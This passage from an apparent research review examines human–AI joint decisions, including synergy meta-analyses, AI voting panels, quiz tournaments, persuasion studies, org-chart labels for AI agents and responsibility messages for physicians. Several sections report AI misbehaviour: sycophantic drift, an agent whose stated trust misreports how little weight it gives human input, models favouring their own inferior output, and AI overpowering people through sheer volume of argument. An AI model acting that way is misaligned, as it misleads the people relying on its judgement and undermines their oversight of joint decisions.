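Both explanations predict that people check less as the AI system becomes more reliable, so finding only this does not distinguish between them and is little help in judging which role is safer. Short experiments can detect free-riding within an afternoon, but they end before a supervisor has had time to lose a skill, so they tend to make peer arrangements look worse than they would over a working year.

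## Laboratory experiments on joint decisions and disagreement

Laboratory experiments have compared how well many pairs of a person and an AI system perform with how well each member performs alone. On average, the pairs do better than the person alone but worse than the better member alone. In nearly all of the older experiments, the person made the final decision, so they are better evidence about taking advice than about working as peers.

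### Pairs compared with their better member

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together. This allows a test for synergy, which means that a pair does better than either member alone.

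The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary), with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

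| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against its better member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Pair against its better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Pair against its better member, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Pair against its better member, person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
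| Pair against its better member, AI system stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The AI systems clearly helped people, but on average the better of the two, human or AI, scored higher alone than the pair did together. The experiments were very different, and almost 98% of the variation between their results came from something other than sampling error, so the results for subgroups of experiments are more informative than the overall average.

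Pairs lost performance in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, but seemed to gain in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 results came from creation tasks and their average gain could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work can be divided, with the person supplying the idea and the AI system filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

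In two tasks from one of the experiments, people and an AI system together did better than either alone only where people were more accurate than the system. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone, the AI system scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI system. On the hotel reviews, people could have scored 73% by accepting every answer the AI system gave, so they must have overruled more of its right answers than its wrong ones.

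A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in this collection, so nearly all the experiments fail the third condition of the four-part test, which requires that neither side's view wins automatically. The loss of 0.23 measures how well people use advice. A pair whose disagreements went to arbitration could do better or worse.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were also older ones that classified or predicted and could not hold a conversation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, but newer evidence does not suggest that the problem was fading. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI in which AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Pairs again beat people working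 alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than their better member (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

Only 171 of the new results, from 54 experiments, included the AI system working alone, so the estimate of the loss comes from a small part of the collection. The researchers' own checks of the AI agents' work were also small. The follow-up includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind current models. If those models are further ahead of people on a task, the earlier split by strength suggests a larger loss when people make the final decision. Pairs did better when the person and the AI system handled different parts of a task, although the researchers did not establish that the division of labour caused the improvement.

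Part of the loss may come from how researchers design experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-analyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 average. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 gave participants such feedback in any condition.

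Results with feedback averaged a g of 0.12 and results without it averaged −0.17, but neither average was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI system explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. Explanations may help only people who can learn, over many cases, which ones tend to accompany right answers. However, only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the credible range for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so some other feature of the experiments could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

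### An AI system with an equal vote

Experiments with true peers are rare. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, set one up with 20 English teachers in China. Two teachers and an AI system formed a panel to rank three school essays for a prize, in four steps:

1. Each member read the essays separately, scored them and proposed a ranking.
2. Each member presented its ranking and reasons to the others, in random order.
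3. All three questioned one another for up to 15 minutes.
4. Each member voted, and the majority decided every place in the ranking.

This procedure meets all four conditions for a peer arrangement. A neural network produced the AI system's scores and explanations, while a hidden human operator chose, within fixed rules, when the system would ask or answer a question. The researchers used an operator because speech technology could not yet keep up with a live discussion.

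The AI system had an equal vote but remained a secondary member of the panel. The teachers thought the system made the result more objective and fair, but found that it could not take in their opinions or build on what others had said. They also disagreed about whether an AI system should have such a role at all. The study covered only ten panels and focused on how the teachers behaved, so it can't show whether the AI system's vote improved the rankings.

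The voting rule limited the AI system's power. Two teachers who agreed could always outvote it, so its vote affected the outcome only when they disagreed. If the panel had consisted of one teacher and two AI systems, the AI systems could have outvoted the teacher whenever they agreed. Giving each member an equal vote therefore protects human control only while people hold the majority.

Language models can now follow a group's conversation, so the rigidity the teachers complained about may no longer be the main obstacle. Deciding how much weight to give a partner's opinion is a more lasting difficulty.

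### How much weight people give a partner

People are poor at weighting opinions by ability, even when they work with other people. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China who made visual judgements together. It estimated how much weight each person gave to the partner's opinion and compared this with the weight that would have made the pair most accurate. People gave the two opinions nearly equal weight regardless of who was better, even after they were told about the gap in ability and even when they could earn money by being accurate together.

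*Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people treat unequal partners as equals to avoid conflict, or to spread responsibility for a difficult decision. This bias may not carry over to an AI partner, because people don't need to spare a computer's feelings. Experiments on estimation suggest that people often give a machine's judgement less weight than their own. In *Reciprocity of social influence*, by Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), people marked where they had seen a dot, saw a partner's mark and could then move towards it. On average, they moved 42% of the way when they believed the partner was a computer, and 34% when they believed it was a person. In a similar experiment in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, people who knew their partner was a computer moved 28% of the way.

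People also fail to notice when a machine is better than they are. In *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) paired people with either a computer or a humanoid robot on a length-judging task. Both machines used the same algorithm, which was more accurate than every participant, but participants received no feedback that would have shown them this. Those paired with the computer rated their own accuracy at 6.3 out of 10 and the computer's at 5.5, while those paired with the robot rated themselves at 6.4 and the robot at 6.2.

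A worked example shows how these habits affect accuracy. Suppose an AI system's estimates have a typical error of 1 unit and a person's have a typical error of 2, and that the errors are independent and unbiased. The best combination gives the AI system's estimate 80% of the weight, which reduces the typical error to 0.89. Equal weights give a typical error of 1.12, so the pair does worse than the AI system alone. If the person moves only 28% of the way from their own estimate towards the AI system's, the typical error is 1.47, so trusting oneself too much does more harm here than treating a more accurate AI system as an equal.

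### When two AI agents agree or clash

A person who works with several AI agents also has to judge what it means when the agents agree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team had up to three people and two agents. On the main set of questions, the people first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw each agent's answer, stated confidence and explanation, and gave the team's final answer.

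The people's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, above the 77.6% a team would have scored by always choosing the better of its two agents' answers in hindsight. Sometimes a team found the right answer in discussion after everyone had started out wrong.

Several features of the tournament favoured cooperation. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI systems have different weaknesses, and the players were experts who saw the same agents succeed and fail over several rounds. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result shows that synergy is possible when abilities differ, but an office can't count on getting problems that bring out those differences.

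Agreement between the agents strongly influenced the players. Teams switched to an AI answer 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right. The most damaging cases were those in which a team began with a wrong answer and one agent gave the same answer. The team then failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all questions.

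Agreement between the agents could also mislead people who had started out right. Teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on the wrong answer. AI agents built on the same model are likely to share some of its errors, so agreement between two of them may add little evidence that an answer is right.

The agents' stated confidence did little to help teams settle disagreements. Teams that cited confidence as their reason for choosing an answer were right 52.3% of the time. The agents expressed confidence differently, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful because the players could check them.

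The tournament also tested the power to stop an AI system. On the opening questions of each round, an agent could answer by itself and lose points for the team, unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Yet Gor and colleagues calculate that only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment and 73% came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. The players were experts who were paying close attention and saw each mistake as it happened. An overseer who learns of errors weeks later would find it much harder to choose when to step in.

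### Making disagreement useful

People might use advice better if they had to discuss it before deciding. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), 153 people estimated applicants' chances of admission to graduate school. One group worked alone. Another made an estimate, then saw an AI system's estimate with an explanation. A third group gave their view of each part of an application, such as grades, then compared these views with the AI system's and discussed the differences with it in writing.

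| Measure | Discussion with the AI system | AI estimate with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Switched to the AI system's view after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Accepted the AI system's view when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI system's view when it was right | 32% | 29% |

Discussion made people less likely to accept wrong answers without making them noticeably more likely to reject right ones. However, people who had the discussion did not do significantly better than people working alone. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI system was right only half the time, which favored people who resisted its answers. With a more accurate system, the same reluctance to switch could have lowered their scores. Each person judged only four applicants, so chance could also have had a large effect on the results.

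An AI system can also encourage disagreement among people without taking a side. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew some facts about the candidates, but each member also had facts that the others lacked, and the group had to combine them to find the best one. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The model did not know the facts about the candidates or which one was best.

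All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the model, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the improvement may reflect easier agreement rather than better judgement. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of playing devil's advocate, because the model did two other things as well. Still, an objector evidently can be useful without knowing the answer. This kind of help also does not require giving the AI system authority, since the model had no vote and no candidate of its own.

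People find it harder to object when group members differ in rank. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, placed 96 people in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In one version, an AI system regularly questioned the majority's view, and people reported a better atmosphere and more satisfaction. In another, the junior could also privately send an objection to the AI system, which reworded it and posted it as its own so that nobody could tell who had objected.

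The private channel led juniors to take part more, but they felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied. An AI system that voices its own disagreement can make dissent seem normal. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior in a similar group said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". When an AI system speaks for a person, that person avoids the risk of objecting but also loses the credit, and the group can dismiss the objection as a machine's routine quibble. It is also unclear from the record who raised the concern, which matters if the decision turns out badly.

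### An AI system that yields or overpowers

A good peer changes its mind when the other side has the better case and otherwise keeps its opinion. The graduate admissions system used a formula for this. After each exchange, its new opinion was a weighted average of its old one and the person's. The weight on its old opinion was 1 minus its uncertainty, and the weight on the person's was the strength of the person's argument. For example, suppose the system estimates that an applicant's grades add 10 percentage points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they add 2. If the system's uncertainty is 0.2 and it scores the argument's strength at 0.4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and its new opinion is that grades add about 7.3 points.

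The formula makes the system yield more when it is unsure and when the person's argument is strong. But it has no term for how often the person is right, so someone who argues well for a mistaken view will move the system in the wrong direction. Ordinary language models do not follow an explicit rule like this. Shi, Hussing and colleagues modelled sycophantic drift in their maze experiments. A language model that drifts in this way cannot serve as a second judge, because its agreement depends on what the person has already said.

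An AI system that yields can also lose influence that it should have. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring found that people take more advice from a human partner who has taken theirs, even when the partner is no more accurate. The effect disappeared when participants believed the partner was a computer. Zonca and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a robot's competence when it followed their advice, although they were reluctant to reveal this to the robot. If a system gives way to be agreeable, people may therefore ignore it later when it is right.

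Other AI systems err in the opposite direction. In *Human aversion?* (2025), an AI agent consistently gave less weight to people's predictions than to those of algorithms, and penalised human errors more severely. The agent's reported trust was a poor guide to the weight it actually gave human input, so asking a system whether it respects its partner's judgement is not an adequate check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this tendency should not arbitrate a dispute over its own answer.

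AI systems are also better than people at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. AI was also about three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

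Much of the advantage came from how quickly the AI systems supplied information and how much of it they supplied. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and message length. An AI system can supply a lot of information quickly even when it is wrong, and a doctor or programmer who has to answer ten plausible points in a few minutes may give in because there is no time to check them.

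Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the person is right in 60 of them. If the AI system wins 90% of the arguments whether or not it is right, the pair makes the right decision in only 42 cases: 36 of the 40 in which the AI system is right, and six of the 60 in which the person is. Always siding with the person would have given 60 right decisions. If the AI system still won 90% of the arguments when it was right but only 30% when it was wrong, the pair would make 78 right decisions. Debate therefore helps only if being right makes an argument much easier to win.

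Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion rather than the accuracy of joint decisions, so their results do not show how much easier it is for an AI system to win a disagreement when it is right. Their finding about speed and length suggests that a workplace could limit both sides to short statements of their evidence and have a third person check those statements before settling the dispute. This would reduce the advantage of saying more, although a short statement can still be persuasive and wrong.

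### Strangers and single sessions

The people in these experiments rarely had a working relationship to protect. Each hiring group consisted of three strangers who met once over text, for a possible bonus of $1.50 each. In the study of seniors and juniors, the researchers assigned ranks at random, so juniors didn't risk their careers by objecting. A nurse or a new programmer who contradicts both a manager and the manager's preferred AI system has more to lose, so short experiments probably underestimate how often such people stay silent.

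Experimenters also usually choose tasks with a known right answer so they can score accuracy. Many decisions at work have no such answer, or people learn it too late to improve. As Córdova and colleagues acknowledge, a discussion aid that helps a group find a decisive fact may not help when no such fact exists.

People's use of AI can change quickly with experience. When the two quiz agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over a tournament with sessions of about two hours. An average over 30 cases mostly reflects how beginners behave. A single session cannot show whether months of practice would make people much better at judging when an AI system is wrong, or whether they would stop checking after a long run of correct answers.

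## Experiments on labels and shared responsibility

People may check an AI system's work more or less carefully depending on what their employer calls the system and who has to answer for its mistakes. Experimenters can test this by giving everyone the same material and varying who they say produced it or is responsible for it. The few experiments so far suggest that sharing a task with a machine can make people miss more errors. However, doctors in one trial did better when reminders of responsibility appeared at the moment they disagreed with the AI system.

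### Managers and the "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that they worked in the United States, Canada and the European Union. Of the managers, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. These are shares of managers from a commercial network of experts, so they do not measure how many companies do either.

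Firms that list AI agents on their org charts do not label them consistently. Among managers at these firms, 51% said their leaders call AI a teammate and 76% said their leaders call it a tool, so at least 27% reported both labels. One executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets as "technically an equivalent peer on your team".

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied the account of where they came from:

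- 261 managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using.
- 274 read that ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. ALEX-3 had been their direct report for six months and appeared on their department's organisation chart.
- 278 read that Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also been a direct report for six months and appeared on the chart.

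Wiles and colleagues measured the quality of each review with an F1 score, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of all the errors that the manager flags, like a diagnostic reader's sensitivity. The score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, precision is 0.7, recall is 0.35 and F1 is 0.47. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but a poor F1, because precision would be so low.

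The managers could also ask for another reviewer. Almost all of them did when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers offered the choice again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Afterwards, the managers divided 100 percentage points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

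Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The average F1 score was 0.48 with the tool label and only 0.004 lower with the AI-employee label. The label mattered among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Measure | Chart firms: AI tool | Chart firms: change with "AI employee" | Other firms: AI tool | Other firms: change with "AI employee" |
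|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Share of errors caught | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| Asked for another reviewer, with tickets at stake | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Accountability given to themselves | 51% | −9 points | 62% | Under +1 point |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

Wiles's explanation is that managers do not see an AI employee's mistakes as theirs to catch. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she says that managers tend to feel responsible for the errors of the people they manage and seem to feel the same about a tool's output. But one manager interviewed for the research said of an AI system's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

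Wiles and colleagues describe an "accountability wedge" between the AI system, which managers hold responsible, and the people who can bear the consequences. They also suggest that the label moves real authority to the AI system.

Wiles interprets the additional requests for review as managers passing the job on, or "kicking it down the road", as she puts it in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The paper's figures also allow a kinder reading. At chart firms, managers caught on average 37% of the errors with the tool label and 30% with the AI-employee label, so many of them needed help. The AI-employee label also made their requests more appropriate. The share who asked for help after a poor review, or declined it after a good one, rose by about 17 percentage points.

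The extra requests for review could make up for the weaker first check under the AI-employee label. Suppose each second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the tool label, managers catch 37% of the errors and half of the managers ask for a second review, so about 49% of the errors are caught in total. With the AI-employee label, managers catch 30% and 72% of the managers ask for a second review. The total is again about 49%, but reaching it requires 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. The extra reviews would not make up for the weaker first check if second reviewers were also less careful because a manager had already looked.

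### How strong the subgroup result is

If the managers who returned for the experiment resembled the full survey sample, about 190 of them worked at chart firms, or roughly 60 for each label. Of the 813 managers, 100 have no F1 score, so the main result depends on a few dozen people in each group.

If the label had the same effect at both kinds of firm, the reported standard errors imply that a difference in F1 at least this large would occur about 3% of the time, and a difference this large in requests for another reviewer about 0.4% of the time. If the researchers had adjusted for testing three main outcomes by dividing the usual 5% threshold by three, the result for requests would still be significant but the F1 result would not. The drop in managers' own accountability is not significant even at the usual threshold. The evidence that the label made managers ask for another reviewer is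 therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them check less accurately.

Wiles and colleagues randomised the labels but could not randomise which firms put AI agents on their organisational charts. These firms were larger, and 43% of their respondents were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% at other firms. The researchers tested whether daily AI use, firm size or working in the technology industry could explain the result, and none produced the same pattern. They report no such test for seniority, although junior managers might respond to the label differently because they have less say over which AI systems their teams use.

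The three accounts also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had made the drafts themselves with a tool that was new to them, while those in the AI employee group read that it had worked for them for six months. It is sensible to check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. These differences cannot easily explain the whole result, since managers at other firms read the same accounts and showed no such effect. But because authorship, familiarity and rank all varied with the label, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "employee".

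Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees differently from human ones. At chart firms, managers who thought they were reviewing Alex's work scored slightly higher than those reviewing the tool's, while those reviewing ALEX-3's work scored lower. But the statistical test behind the conclusion assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of firm, so it does not directly compare Alex with ALEX-3 among managers at chart firms.

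ALEX-3 was also not a peer under the four-part test. It reported to the manager, who alone decided whether to approve the documents, and it could not object to a correction. People usually have a clearer duty to check a subordinate's work than a colleague's, so the effect might be larger with a true peer. It might also be smaller, because a peer's objections could draw attention to errors.

The March 2026 paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but the year appears to be a slip. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's registry, gives the same days as the paper but in 2026, from 9 to 16 January. It gives the registration date as 6 January 2026, so the researchers registered the trial before the experiment began.

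The public part of the registry entry lists error detection and requests for further review as outcomes, but does not mention accountability or a comparison by organisation chart. The researchers keep the full analysis plan private, so outsiders cannot check whether they planned that comparison. They asked about charts in the first survey, so they were interested in the subject before they saw any results, but they may have decided to make the result for the chart firms their main finding only after they saw that the overall effect was close to zero.

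BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers in the same experiment identified 18% fewer errors, the number that Ferrazzi and Smith also cite. The paper's figure is 16%, which is the fall in F1 (0.069) divided by the average F1 with the tool label (0.44). F1 also depends on false alarms, so this is not a 16% fall in the number of errors caught, although the paper's abstract describes it as one. The share of errors caught fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. BCG's 18% probably measures the same fall using slightly different data or calculations, since the March figures do not reproduce it exactly.

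Some summaries of the experiment make larger claims than the paper supports. BCG's summary presents the 18% as an effect on managers in general, not only those at chart firms. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, write that the experiment found humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust. The March paper supports this only with correlations from the survey, and in the experiment the label did not significantly change how worried managers were about their jobs. The label also did not increase their wish to adopt AI, but about 90% of the tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. HCAMag describes a later version, from July 2026, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, which still gives 16%.

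### Doctors told how responsibility was divided

The managers' experiment measured accountability but did not tell anyone how to divide it. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, did so with 105 licensed physicians in China. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each of four groups. The researchers varied what they told each group about the division of responsibility between the physician and the developers of the AI system:

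- The control group received no message about responsibility.
- The full-responsibility group read that responsibility lay entirely with the physician.
- The equal-responsibility group read that the physician and the developers shared it equally.
- The dynamic-responsibility group saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI system disagreed.

The article's text summarises these messages without quoting them, so it is hard to tell how the dynamic message divided responsibility or whether it also encouraged the physicians to think again.

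Each physician worked through ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician moved on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise the original diagnosis and give a new confidence rating.

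| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians in the dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than those in the control group. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. The equal group did worse than the control group, but the difference might be due to chance (P = .07), since the 95% confidence interval runs from 20 percentage points worse to one point better. The equal group's accuracy was also ten points lower than the full-responsibility group's (P = .047). That difference would no longer be statistically significant after adjusting for the six comparisons between groups, while the dynamic group's advantage over the control group would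 still be.

The equal group's poor calibration is clearer. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Liu and Wu measured the gap between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy, so a lower number is better. If the gap compares a physician's average confidence with the share of correct answers, and if it reflects overconfidence, the control group's confidence would have averaged about 0.74 and the equal group's about 0.88, although the equal group was right only half the time. Overconfidence of this size would mislead any colleague who used confidence to settle a disagreement.

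The equal and dynamic groups both found the work easier and the collaboration more effective than the control group did, but the dynamic group was much more accurate. Physicians' satisfaction with the arrangement therefore did not indicate whether it helped them make the right diagnosis.

Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing may have diffused responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Their other results make this explanation less certain. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with GPT-5.2 and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. Initial accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the dynamic group must have made better changes than the equal group. The article's text does not report GPT-5.2's accuracy on its own, which would help show whether the equal group trusted bad advice or misused good advice.

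The reminders may also have worked because they interrupted physicians at a disagreement, which could lead to a second look whatever the message. A fairer test would show another group an equally noticeable prompt without the message about responsibility. Like arbitration, such reminders can't catch cases where the physician and the AI system make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might ignore the reminders over time.

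The groups were also too small to measure moderate effects well. Given how much individual scores varied, a trial would need about 50 physicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points. Liu and Wu report that a computer assigned physicians by simple randomisation. Each of the four groups had exactly 24 people, which that method would produce only about one time in a thousand, so recruitment may have continued until every group was full. Liu and Wu registered their plan on a research website before collecting data, but registered the study as a clinical trial only later. The journal allowed this as an exception to its rules because it judged the risk of bias to be low.

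The physicians shared responsibility with the system's developers, who can pay damages. The result may not apply when a hospital tells a physician to share responsibility with the AI system itself, which can't pay damages. Wrong answers couldn't harm any patients in the trial, so the messages could affect the physicians' sense of duty but not their legal risk. The trial is therefore a weak test of the economic theory of free-riding.

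### Work that a robot has already checked

People can relax their checking even when nobody has mentioned responsibility. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to find manufacturing defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half believed a robot had already inspected each board, and saw the defects it had marked. The images were blurred until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record how long each person searched and how much of the board they uncovered.

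Of the five defects the robot missed, people working with it found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, spent a similar time searching, and reported similar effort and a similar sense of responsibility for the task. The researchers concluded that people working with the robot may have looked at the boards without paying as much attention to what they saw.

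This matters for any employer that uses activity records as evidence of oversight. A log would have shown that both groups inspected the boards equally thoroughly, and asking people whether they felt responsible would not have revealed the problem either. The problem showed up only when the inspections were checked against known defects.

The result fits diffusion of responsibility, but the robot's partners also had a more sensible reason to relax, because they had seen it mark many defects correctly and could expect few others. They also came across unmarked defects less often than people who worked alone, and people generally miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. The experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of feeling that somebody else shares the job.

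The pair may still miss fewer defects than a lone inspector if the robot catches enough of them. If the five defects were typical, people working alone missed 16% of all defects, and the robot's partners missed 34% of those the robot left. The pair would then do better if the robot caught more than about 53% of all defects.

### Blame when both make mistakes

A person who relaxes because an AI system shares the work may still take most of the blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a back-up driver shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine.

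When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The human's error seems to draw attention away from the machine's. A general reluctance to blame machines cannot explain this result, because people readily blamed a machine that was solely at fault.

The managers at chart firms shifted accountability in the opposite direction. They assigned 19% of it to the AI system when it was labeled a tool and about 27% when it was labeled an AI employee. The two studies involved different people and very different harms, and the managers were dividing accountability for their own work rather than a stranger's. But if both patterns hold in the same workplace, people will feel less accountable while they work and receive more of the blame when something goes wrong. The threat of blame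 would then do little to make them careful, because they would not expect to be blamed.

When a human and an AI system both make mistakes, the human's mistake could reduce public pressure on the developer to fix the system. Awad and colleagues feared that leaving standards for partly automated cars to juries could therefore fail to make the cars safe. However, their participants judged short written stories, without the evidence and legal instructions that jurors hear in a trial.

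### Sharing or unclear assignment

These experiments leave open whether people check less because they share responsibility or because nobody has made clear which check is theirs. If sharing responsibility is the cause, two peers will check less even with a precise written agreement about who checks what. If unclear assignment is the cause, they can share a decision safely as long as each knows what to examine.

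The best evidence against sharing responsibility comes from Liu and Wu's trial, in which the equal-responsibility group did worse than physicians with full responsibility, even though its members knew their share. But a statement that two parties share responsibility equally clarifies only accountability. A physician would know how to divide the blame for a missed heart attack, but not whose job it is to rule one out.

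Physicians normally assume that a diagnosis is their responsibility, so the control group, which received no message, probably began with the same belief as the full-responsibility group. This would explain why the two groups' scores were nearly identical. The control group therefore does not show what happens when it is unclear who is responsible.

The managers' experiment gives some evidence, from its human-employee condition, that sharing responsibility can be harmless. Across all firms, managers who thought that Alex, the human employee, had drafted the documents caught about as many errors as those who thought they had used an AI tool. They assigned 12 percentage points more of the accountability to their team, but this came mostly from the AI system's share, and their own share hardly changed. Managers have long experience of supervising people, and most know that they have to check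 a new colleague's work, but there is no equally settled custom for an AI employee.

Unclear duties seem to explain the results somewhat better than sharing responsibility does. In the medical trial, the most successful message appeared at a particular disagreement, which gave the physician a definite occasion to act, while the statement of full responsibility had almost no effect. This evidence is thin because it depends heavily on 24 physicians who saw a reminder that may have worked for other reasons. The circuit-board experiment also suggests that clear duties would not solve the whole problem. Its participants knew exactly what to look for and felt responsible for finding it, yet those with a robot partner still missed more.

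Wiles advises giving each AI agent one owner, who is held responsible for its errors. None of these experiments tested that remedy in a company. The full-responsibility group is the closest comparison, and its result is discouraging, although physicians may have had less to gain from being held responsible than managers who believe an AI employee's errors are someone else's responsibility. An owner would also need a defined task, such as recalculating the totals in every budget before reading the AI system's summary.

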